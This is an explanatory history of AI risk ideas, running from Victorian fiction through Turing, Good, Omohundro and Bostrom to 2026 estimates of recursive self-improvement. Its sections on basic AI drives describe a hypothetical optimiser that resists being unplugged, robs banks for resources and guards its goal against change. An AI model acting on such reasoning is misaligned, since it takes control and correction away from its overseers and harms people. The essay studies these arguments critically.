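# Friendly AI and the dangerous AI optimiser before they had names: science fiction, early AI writing and the question of who was first

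## What later writers meant by friendly AI and a dangerous optimiser

Friendly AI is an early name for a highly capable artificial intelligence whose designers have given it goals that are good for people and stay good as the system develops. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), written for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most researchers today instead speak of "alignment", the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value.

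Both terms are associated with a disaster in which a very capable machine is given a badly chosen goal, pursues it competently and, without malice, destroys things people value along the way. Such a machine is an optimiser, a system that picks whichever actions score highest on some measure, whatever else they change.

Parts of these ideas are much older than the terms. They appear in fiction from the 1860s onward, and in the writing of Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, mathematicians who thought about intelligent machines when computers were new. It is hard to judge how much these earlier writers had worked out, because a story can end in the same disaster as the later argument for quite different reasons. Comparing them requires a fairly exact understanding of the later argument.

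### How an optimiser chooses

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Steve Omohundro built a warning about AI on this idea in a ten-minute lecture in Memphis in 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). For each possible action, an optimiser that is unsure what will happen multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and the optimiser takes the action with the highest total.

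Omohundro's running example is a robot that plays chess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its utility is the number of games it wins this year, and that it has two options. It can go on playing with its own computer, for a certain 100 wins. Or it can break into a hospital's computers and use them to search more deeply. The break-in works nine times in ten; the robot then wins 140 games and the hospital loses its patient records. One time in ten it fails, and the robot wins only 60. The expected utility of breaking in is

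0.9 × 140 + 0.1 × 60 = 132

which beats 100, so the robot breaks in. It has nothing against the hospital. The records have a weight of zero in the sum because nobody thought to put them there.

A designer who notices this can add a penalty for lost records. With a penalty of 30 wins, the total is 0.9 × (140 − 30) + 0.1 × 60 = 105, and the robot still breaks in. With a penalty of 50, the total is 87, and the robot leaves the hospital alone. So the designer has to think of the records, set the penalty for losing them above about 36 wins, and then set a large enough penalty for everything else that a clever robot might sacrifice to win a few more games.

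Omohundro bases his expectation that machines would behave like this on the expected utility theorem, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1940s. Roughly, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising some expected utility can lose resources without getting anything it values in return. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Omohundro argues that a machine able to rewrite itself would look for such faults and remove them. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, is more guarded in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He points out that an agent may lose little by keeping a few inconsistencies if it does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit them, and that removing them takes effort. The pure optimiser is probably best treated as a limiting case, which real machines might approach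 to different degrees.

### The argument in its parts

Yudkowsky once asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of a list of statements he denied, and Caplan (2016) answered them one by one. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of that item too full of jargon to judge. Splitting the argument up this way lets a sceptic say which parts he rejects. It is just as useful for history, since an old text may contain one part without the others.

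Good proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to make itself cleverer would then find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind, a process he called the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, think it could be fast, but they also note that the easiest improvements come first, so diminishing returns may slow it. Speed matters to the argument mainly because, if a machine with a bad goal improves slowly, people have time to notice and repair it.

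A stated goal may omit something its author cares about, as the chess robot's did. Yudkowsky and colleagues hold that this is hard to avoid because human values are extremely complicated and people cannot see the complication by looking inward. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine could therefore understand what its makers meant and still have no reason to care. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that it is easy to give a machine any goal one likes.

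A machine ordered to protect people can end up ruling them. If it is scored only on keeping everybody safe, it loses points for every freedom that carries a risk and gains none for freedom itself. A goal can therefore go wrong even when it is about people from the start. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned of a related outcome he called a "false utopia", a state of affairs that looks desirable beforehand but turns out to have lost things essential to human flourishing.

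Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody programs those aims in. Omohundro (2008) opened the paper behind his talk by asking whether a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, worked through examples. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it, and its utility function attaches no negative weight to murder. It also has reasons to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors, and to improve its search algorithm, because the work is done once and the benefit lasts. It would resist being changed to value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. These are instrumental goals, which an agent has only because they help with some other aim. Bostrom turned the pattern into a general thesis, but added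 that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has rivals of similar power or no easy way to expand.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) rejects Omohundro's chess robot. It takes him to be describing AIs of the kind we already have, and calls the result a fantasy. The complaint seems fair for an ordinary chess program, which searches over board positions and has no representation of being unplugged. But Omohundro's argument requires a system with some ability to model the future effects of its actions, and it applies only if that model includes the machine's own off switch. He did blur this point by telling his audience that sufficiently powerful versions of every system at the conference would end up this way.

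The last part is that designers must get the goal right at the start. Bostrom's 2003 paper argues that an agent whose top goal is X, and which expects X to fare worse if it came to want Y, will not rationally make itself want Y. A machine would therefore guard its top goal, whether good or bad. The hope behind Friendly AI is that a machine given a good goal would keep it, but the makers of a machine with a bad goal might not get a second try. This argument depends heavily on the supposition that the machine has a clear and stable top goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a Philosophical Disquisitions commentary on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* of the same year, observes that he appeals to final goals that *could* be stable and overwhelming. Bostrom himself doubts that humans have a clear top goal. If the goals of advanced machines were as unclear as ours may be, the warning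 about one wrong goal would lose some of its force, and so would the promise of a design that stays friendly.

### Revolt, replacement and dependence

People had feared their machines for a long time before anyone made this argument, and mostly for other reasons.

Revolt is the most familiar of them. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student makes a living creature, abandons it, breaks a promise to make it a companion and suffers its revenge. Aberystwyth University's notes on machines in fiction describe the creature as a creation that acquires autonomy and makes demands on its creator. It demands what a lonely person would, and a kinder maker might have come to no harm. Kindness would not protect the owner of the chess robot, because the robot's score doesn't depend on how people treat it.

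Yudkowsky thought the whole theme of AI rebellion "outright silly". Human ancestors lived in tribes where politics decided who got food and mates, so people evolved emotions for detecting exploitation, resenting it and overthrowing the chief. A machine without that history has no such emotions unless somebody builds them in. The 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues attributes the danger to indifference rather than resentment, because humans need scarce resources such as energy to survive and an AI may have other uses for them.

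In stories of replacement, machines succeed humans as one species follows another. Samuel Butler's 1863 newspaper letter on machines as our successors is an early example. The machines in such a story need not have a misstated goal, or any goal at all. Aberystwyth University's notes cite the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who linked the fear of being replaced to the fact that people die and others take their places.

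The classic story about dependence on machines is E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live underground in private rooms while a worldwide Machine meets every bodily need, which leaves them free to think but physically feeble. A "mending apparatus" repairs the Machine until the apparatus itself decays, and the story ends with an apocalyptic collapse. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, note that Forster acknowledged Butler's influence. Forster's Machine kills people by breaking down, which better maintenance would have prevented, whereas an optimiser does its damage while working properly.

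### *R.U.R.* and the four levels of statement

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. Rossum's Universal Robots* is a good test case because histories of AI risk often begin near it. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of ways AI could harm whole societies, Critch and Russell (2023) write that fiction recognised the risk first, and they name Butler and Čapek. In the online chronology *History of AI Risk Thought*, pedrochaves also lists the play right after Butler.

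Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* in 1920. It premiered in Prague in early 1921 and reached New York in 1922, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The play brought the word "robot" into English, though its robots are biochemical copies of people, without anything unnecessary for work. Domin, who speaks for the factory, tells a visitor that the best worker is the cheapest one, and that robots have "an enormously developed intelligence" but no soul. He also says that a working machine must not play the piano or feel happy.

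Then one of the factory's scientists tries giving robots more human feelings, including pain and irritability. In Taylor and Dorin's summary, the robots come to despise their masters, rise up and surround the factory. The people inside have only the written formula for the living material left to bargain with. Without it, the robots cannot make more robots and will die out.

A story can show artificial beings destroying humanity without containing an optimiser, as Čapek's does. On this telling, if the scientist had left the robots as they were, they would have had no contempt for their masters and no reason to rebel. The chess robot's behaviour doesn't depend on feelings, since it never had any. Nor are Čapek's robots carrying out an instruction too well, because they have stopped carrying it out. The company most resembles an optimiser, if anything in the play does, because it removes from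 the worker whatever is unprofitable, but people run it. The siege is a little closer to the later argument, because the robots need the formula to continue, much as the chess robot needs its power supply. But the chess robot's reason to continue follows from its goal of winning at chess, while Čapek derives his robots' wish to survive from no other goal.

A text can state an idea at four levels. The first is an image of the outcome, such as machines wiping out humanity. The second adds a mechanism, the chain of events that leads there. The third is an argument for expecting those events in general, outside the one story. The fourth is a formal model, with definitions exact enough for others to derive and check the result. Omohundro's chess robot is a third-level argument that relies on fourth-level work. The expected utility theorem is mathematics, but the step from the theorem to bank robbery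 is ordinary reasoning.

*R.U.R.* has the full image and also a mechanism, in which the robots develop feelings, then contempt for humans, and then revolt. Domin's speech offers an argument of sorts for expecting firms to make cheap artificial workers, but the play gives no argument for expecting an uprising. The uprising depends on one man's experiment, and nothing in the plot implies that another factory would go the same way. The play has no formal model, though one would hardly expect it to. As a statement about indifferent optimisers, then, *R.U.R.* reaches only the first level. Critch and Russell's remark is right about the fear of catastrophe from artificial workers, but they credit Wiener, not Čapek, with identifying the difficulty of putting the right purpose into a machine.

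None of this is a criticism of the play. Čapek complained that critics made too much of the robots, and said he was "much more interested in men". According to Seton Hill University, English readers of the 1920s also read a somewhat altered version, because the translator, Paul Selver, merged two robot characters and considerably toned down the ending.

We can ask the same questions of the texts below, one part of the argument at a time. Taylor and Dorin, Aberystwyth University and pedrochaves cover the fiction. Critch and Russell cover the scientists up to Minsky, as does pedrochaves.

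| Year | Text | Form | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler, "Darwin Among the Machines" | Newspaper letter | Machines as humanity's successors |
| 1909 | E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops" | Story | Dependence on a machine that fails |
| 1920 | Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* | Play | Revolt of artificial workers |
| 1932 | John W. Campbell, "The Last Evolution" | Story | Machines that design better machines and outlast humanity |
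| 1942 | Isaac Asimov, "Runaround" | Story | Rules for robots, the Three Laws |
| 1947 | Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands" | Story | Robots that take an order to guard people literally |
| 1951 | Alan Turing, two talks | Talks | A computer scientist's early warning |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener, on the purpose put into a machine | Article | The purpose may differ from what people want |
| 1965 | I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | Paper | The intelligence explosion |
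| 1984 | Marvin Minsky, afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names* | Essay | The difficulty of telling a machine what we want |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* | Technical report | Design of goals that are good for people |
| 2003 | Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Paper | The paperclip maximiser, which turns the Earth into paperclip factories |
| 2008 | Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* | Paper | Reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources |
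| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Book | Final and instrumental goals of a superintelligence |

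## Machines that design better machines

On Good's account, an intelligence explosion begins when a machine can design a better machine than itself. For most of the century before him, writers who imagined machines improving from one generation to the next were thinking of breeding rather than design. Taylor and Dorin quote the narrator of *Coningsby*, an 1844 novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, who looks at industrial Manchester and calls machines making machines a "mystery of mysteries". Fifteen years later, Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* gave anyone who wondered about such machines a theory of how they might improve without anybody planning it.

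### Machines that people breed

The botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, used boats to explain natural selection in 1860. Owners alter their boats, keep the sorts that work best and let the others go out of use. If boats could have offspring, Gray wrote, they would inherit the alterations, as cattle do. Gray meant this only as an illustration, but according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, it may be the first published comparison between biological evolution and the development of technology.

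Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper and signed it "Cellarius". The letter follows machinery from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the time, and remarks that machines have developed far faster than animals or plants. Butler argues that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things. People keep making the kinds that serve them, and the other kinds die out. He traces the watch back to the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century, and thinks clocks may one day go extinct if everybody comes to use watches. Through this process, machines could overtake humanity even if nobody wants them to and each customer only wants a better watch.

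Butler expects machines to overtake us all the same. Their makers keep adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thinks will be to machines what intellect has been to people, until we stand to them as dogs and horses stand to us. For most of the letter he describes this as rather comfortable. The machines will look after us because they need us to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. He says their reproduction will stay in human hands, but a few lines later he is less sure, because people also have an interest in machines developing reproductive organs of their own, though he can hardly imagine it. He ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

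On the four-level scale, the letter goes beyond an image of the outcome. It describes a mechanism and argues that it should keep working because each step is in somebody's interest. But the improvements come from inventors, not from the machines. A better watch is no better at designing watches, so the inventors don't speed up as their products improve.

Butler returned to the subject several times without settling on one view. In a letter of 1865 he treated machines as extra limbs that make people more capable. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he argued that the industrial system reproduces as a whole. One steam engine does not give birth to another, but some flowers need bees to reproduce, and nearly every machine is made with the help of other machines. People pay for this because they believe they benefit from making machines "breed better and better", and Butler saw no limit to how far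 these improvements could accumulate. By then he feared that humans would degenerate as a result.

This version involves some real feedback, because an accurate lathe helps an engineer build a more accurate one. But the engineer still has to think of the improvement without the lathe's help.

Around 1867, before he became one of the founders of neoclassical economics, Alfred Marshall wrote a paper called "Ye Machine" for a discussion club at Cambridge. His machine has sensors, limbs and a brain made of wheels. When two wheels happen to turn together, the machine joins them with a light band, and each repetition tightens the band, so that turning one wheel later tends to turn the other. We would call this associative learning. The machine also learns from the good and bad results of its actions. Marshall then supposes that it makes others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those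 best suited to their surroundings get fuel most easily and run longest, so natural selection acts on them directly and no human needs to choose among them.

Marshall gave the machine a second layer of wheels, its "cerebrum", which lets it reason about sequences of future events. Such a machine might in principle think about how to build a better one, but in the passage on descendants he leaves the differences between parent and offspring to chance. The paper was not published until 1994, so it can have influenced hardly anyone outside the club.

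George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), has a short dialogue on machines that acquire "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction". Butler thought she had taken it from *Erewhon*. Her pessimistic narrator expects the machines to put unskilled workers out of a job first and the most intellectual people later, after which humanity dwindles away. Eliot adds the idea that the machines feel nothing. The narrator suggests that consciousness may be an "idle parasite" that our species would do better without, and pictures a planet full of beings that carry out changes as intricate as human language with nobody to experience them. Eliot thus separates ability from feeling, as the later argument does, but she has no new account of how the machines would improve.

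### Machines as their own designers

Evolution by selection requires no understanding of why some variants last and others don't. Deliberate redesign requires a designer who finds out what is wrong with the present machine and changes it. Such a designer can make in one step a change that selection would reach through many small ones, or never. If the designer is itself a machine, improving the machine may also improve the designer, a feedback loop that is absent from selection among watches.

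Machines in fiction had gone from breeding to designing by 1929, when the magazine *Weird Tales* printed "Automata" by the British writer S. Fowler Wright. In Taylor and Dorin's account, his machines first stop needing people to service them, then reproduce, and then design their own offspring. Wright still presents their takeover as the next stage of evolution, as Butler did, although no species in Darwin's theory designs its offspring.

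John W. Campbell, who later became an influential science fiction editor, wrote about machines that design better machines in "The Last Evolution" (1932). People and intelligent machines are living together peacefully when invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a super-intelligent machine to fight them, this machine starts further rounds of design, and the last machine in the series defeats the invaders. By then the invaders have wiped out humanity. Earlier, one of the last two humans takes comfort that the machines will go on, and that their kind of flesh "overnight leaps ahead to new heights" where ours needed thousands of years for a single step. The story therefore already contains the idea that self-design would be *fast*.

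In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a humanlike race on a distant planet builds a thinking machine and sets it the task of making better versions of itself. The final version looks after all their needs, and they lose their intelligence and their manners and begin to treat it as a god. It concludes that its presence harms them and leaves the planet. The self-improving machines in Campbell's two stories do not turn against anyone or pursue bad goals. He described the mechanism of the intelligence explosion, but not the danger that Yudkowsky and Bostrom later attached to it. He also did not explain why each round of design should succeed.

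### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann approached the question through the mathematics of automata, machines that follow fixed rules. In a 1948 lecture, quoted in the online timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he accepted that simple automata can only build things simpler than themselves, but proposed that above a certain minimum level of complication, automata can reproduce themselves or "even construct higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois the next year, he called the process above this critical size potentially "explosive", since each automaton could produce others more complex and of higher potential than itself.

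In Campbell's fiction, machines that build other machines simply go on improving. Von Neumann's lectures added a condition, that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can build more complex ones, while those below it build simpler ones. However, he was speaking about complexity, and a more complex machine isn't necessarily cleverer. He also says nothing about speed in these passages, so an "explosive" series of automata in his sense could take a million years.

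### Was Turing joking?

Alan Turing gave two talks in 1951 that historians of AI risk often cite. One was *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. From this he concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

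The philosopher Diane Proudfoot has objected that Turing was making fun of panic about computers, and Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* makes the same case. Newspapers of the late 1940s predicted that the "controlled monster" would become the monster in control, and one found a pilot model of Turing's own computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. He certainly joked about the subject, and told the press that another machine would be the best judge of a sonnet written by a machine. On this reading, his mention of *Erewhon*, a satire, is ironic, and so is his remark elsewhere that we face "a similar danger and humiliation" from the possibility of being superseded by the pig or the rat. The article adds that in 1951 he called the prospect of machines superseding us "remote", and that in 1952 he said it would be at least a hundred years before a computer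 passed his own test for thinking.

The reference to *Erewhon* and the remark about the pig come from different talks. Turing mentioned the pig and the rat in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated in July. He said that we don't worry about pigs and rats because they have lived beside us for so long without getting much cleverer, but that the new danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, he thought, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and acknowledged that it could give us anxiety. His tone is wry, but he uses the contrast with the pig to present machines as the more serious case.

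In his talk for *The '51 Society*, Turing also reasons his way to the conclusion that machines will take control, and introduces it with "therefore". His "not take long" counts from the day machine thinking begins, not from 1951, so it doesn't conflict with a wait of a hundred years. The objection does succeed against anyone who presents Turing as an alarmed prophet, since he recommended no precautions in these passages and plainly found the newspapers silly. But he seems to have seriously expected machines to take control eventually.

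Turing is an early source for the claim that machines would overtake us quickly, but a doubtful one for the intelligence explosion. His machines get ahead by learning, keeping what they have learned and sharing it with each other, but he does not have them design their successors.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good first put the pieces together in 1959. Once a machine is good enough, he wrote in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, people can set it to work "designing an even better machine", and at that point an "explosion" will clearly occur. The machines will then take over all the problems of science and technology. (He had views on what aims to give them, which belong to the history of Friendly AI.)

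The most often quoted version is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a note to the paper, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good says that it was based on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and that the first draft dates from April 1963. Little of the paper is about the intelligence explosion. Good thought that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the brain, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memories. He adapted the theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that brain cells which are active together become linked, a principle Marshall had used in his machine of wheels and bands a century earlier.

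The argument itself is short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

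In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

The step to line 3 is stronger than it may look. If people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than people, it should be able to design something better than anything people can design, including itself. But the argument has a gap, because Good compares the machine with any single human. Thousands of engineers, building on each other's results for decades, may be able to design a machine that is a better designer than any one of them but not better than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine could close the gap, but that takes hardware, which Good's definition doesn't guarantee.

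The step to line 4 has a more serious problem. Suppose that each machine designs a better one, but that the gains shrink by half every time. Ability then goes from 1 to 1.5, to 1.75, to 1.875, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, as line 3 requires, but none reaches 2. Line 4 follows only if the gains don't shrink too quickly and successive rounds of design don't take longer and longer. Good writes "unquestionably" but offers no evidence for either condition.

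Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up Good's idea in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. His most useful addition to Good's mechanism is the speed of thought. To argue that people could not keep such a machine confined, he asks the reader to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Speed also matters to the intelligence explosion, because a designer who thinks faster can finish each round of design sooner. But if the designer has to build a prototype and wait for test results, a faster mind saves only part of the time.

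The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 so that critics could see where to object. He used "AI" for a system of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He qualified all three premises with the condition that nothing prevents these developments, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system.

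Chalmers supports the premise about AI+ by supposing that we will create AI with a method we can extend. If we create it by writing and training programs, we can probably write and train better ones. Ordinary human reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but we can't extend it to produce greater intelligence. For the premise about AI++, he relies on a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. A system that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can then design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. Good left this claim out. If it fails, the result is the halving series above, and Chalmers recognised diminishing returns as one of the better objections to his argument.

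### How much depends on one exponent

A simple growth model makes the disagreement easier to see. Let I be a machine's ability, with a value of 1 at the start, and let it grow at the rate

dI/dt = k × I^p

where k sets the initial pace and the exponent p expresses how strongly present ability affects further progress. If people do all the designing and better machines are no help to them, p is 0. If p is 0.5, a machine with 10 per cent more ability makes progress about 5 per cent faster. With p at 1 it makes progress 10 per cent faster, and with p at 2 it makes progress 21 per cent faster. Solving the equation for k = 0.1 a year gives these abilities:

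| Exponent p | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | infinite |

For p = 1, ability doubles every 6.9 years. For p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the next takes 11.7. For p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the first ten years. No real machine becomes infinitely able, so the last entry in the table only means that something outside the equation, such as a shortage of power or chips, must limit growth before then.

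All four rows have the same starting point and initial pace, and in three of them the machine helps design its successor. An explosion happens only if p is greater than 1, so the dispute is about p, and none of the early texts contains an estimate of it. Butler's claim that he saw no limits to accumulated improvement is compatible with every row. Campbell's overnight leaps and Good's "unquestionably" both suggest a high value, but neither man measured anything, because even in 1965 there was nothing to measure.

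Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later recast Good's paragraph as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", roughly how much additional intelligence one gets by using intelligence to produce more of it. Yudkowsky called the subject an open problem.

The value of p is also hard to infer from early progress. After five years the machine with p = 1 has reached 1.65 and the machine with p = 2 has reached 2.00, and someone who did not know k could explain either figure with either exponent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a different model, built around a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics. This number compares the strength of the feedback from AI into AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is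 above 1 and die away if it is below 1, much as in von Neumann's account of automata on either side of his critical size. A system can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be very fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

### The feedback loop in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems, so researchers can try to estimate p. The usual modern name for the process is "recursive self-improvement", but people use the term in several senses. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, some to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to a process with no humans in it. Butler's factories come close to meeting the loosest of these definitions.

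Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the strictest definition, an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and concludes "We are not there yet". The company reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines of code are not always better code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

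These figures are mostly about carrying out work, but Good's argument depends on machines that can also decide what to try. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions, chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the same judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

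The size of a speed-up also depends on how much there was left to improve. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real-world gains. The Decoder describes a similar test by METR that began from a much harder starting point. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. METR gave six AI models code that was already close to the record, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, alluding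 to the common complaint that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. If the higher apples remain out of reach, the gains shrink from round to round, as in the halving series.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to quantify the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that his explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something else holds back the loop. Their central quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of improvement in AI algorithms rises when the algorithms themselves get 1 per cent better, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. In the simple model above, this elasticity is p. Below 1 progress fizzles out, at 1 it is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates without further outside input. For ordinary industries, from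 farming to semiconductors, economists have found values well below 1.

AI differs because better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues test whether this is enough by multiplying three numbers and checking whether the product exceeds 1.

- The return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
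- The effect of better algorithms on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, the index rises by about 6.5 points.
- The effect of capability on research effort, meaning how much more research a company gets done for each additional point on the index.

Nobody knows the last number, the productivity gain from each point. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is just under 1, the loop sustains itself if each point adds a little over 15 per cent. For a rough estimate, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the recent Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point over the same stretch would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

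On these figures, the feedback loop is real but not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the true average is probably further below the 15 per cent threshold. They also point out that a researcher's gain on particular tasks overstates the gain in research, because labour is only one input to research. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which the models became much more useful. If the first eight points had added 3 per cent each and the last eight 15 per cent each, the average would still be about 9, and the loop would be at the threshold today. Cunningham and colleagues think the value has been rising and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The other two numbers are also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold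 in six months. If research effort is therefore growing faster than the assumed tripling, and algorithms have not sped up to match, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

Crossing it would not guarantee an explosion in Good's sense either, because p can fall again. Suppose that training a model involves two stages of 50 hours each and that AI can speed up only one of them. However good it becomes at that stage, the other still takes 50 hours, so the whole process gets at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Anthropic has a mild case of this problem, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, and the reviewing delays the rest of the work. Data, computing power and experiments that take a fixed time could all limit progress in the same way on a larger scale. In METR's note on the paper,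 two of the paper's co-authors review these bottlenecks and find overwhelming evidence for none of them, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much faster algorithms improve when the models get better.

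## Machines that do what was asked and not what was meant

An intelligence explosion would make a machine better at pursuing its goal without improving the goal. Long before there were computers, people told stories about powerful servants who were given careless orders, and Norbert Wiener used such stories to explain his worries about automation. Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. He retold the same three stories in both an article for the journal *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), and a short book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964).

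### Three tales about magic

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a sorcerer goes out and leaves his apprentice to fill a water barrel. The boy is lazy, so he uses a half-remembered spell of his master's to make a broom fetch the water. The broom works promptly and efficiently. When the barrel overflows, the boy can't recall the words that stop the broom, and he would drown if the sorcerer did not come home.

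In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a sergeant-major back from India shows an English family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The father wishes for £200. Soon a man from his son's factory tells the parents that their son has died in an accident there and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is offering them £200. The parents wish him back, hear a knock at the door in the night, and use their last wish to send the ghost away.

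The third tale, from the *Arabian Nights*, is about a fisherman who pulls a sealed jar out of the sea and opens it. The jinni inside had at first meant to give power and riches to whoever freed him, but after ages in the jar he decided to kill that person instead. The fisherman flatters him into showing how such a great being could fit into such a small jar, then puts the lid back on.

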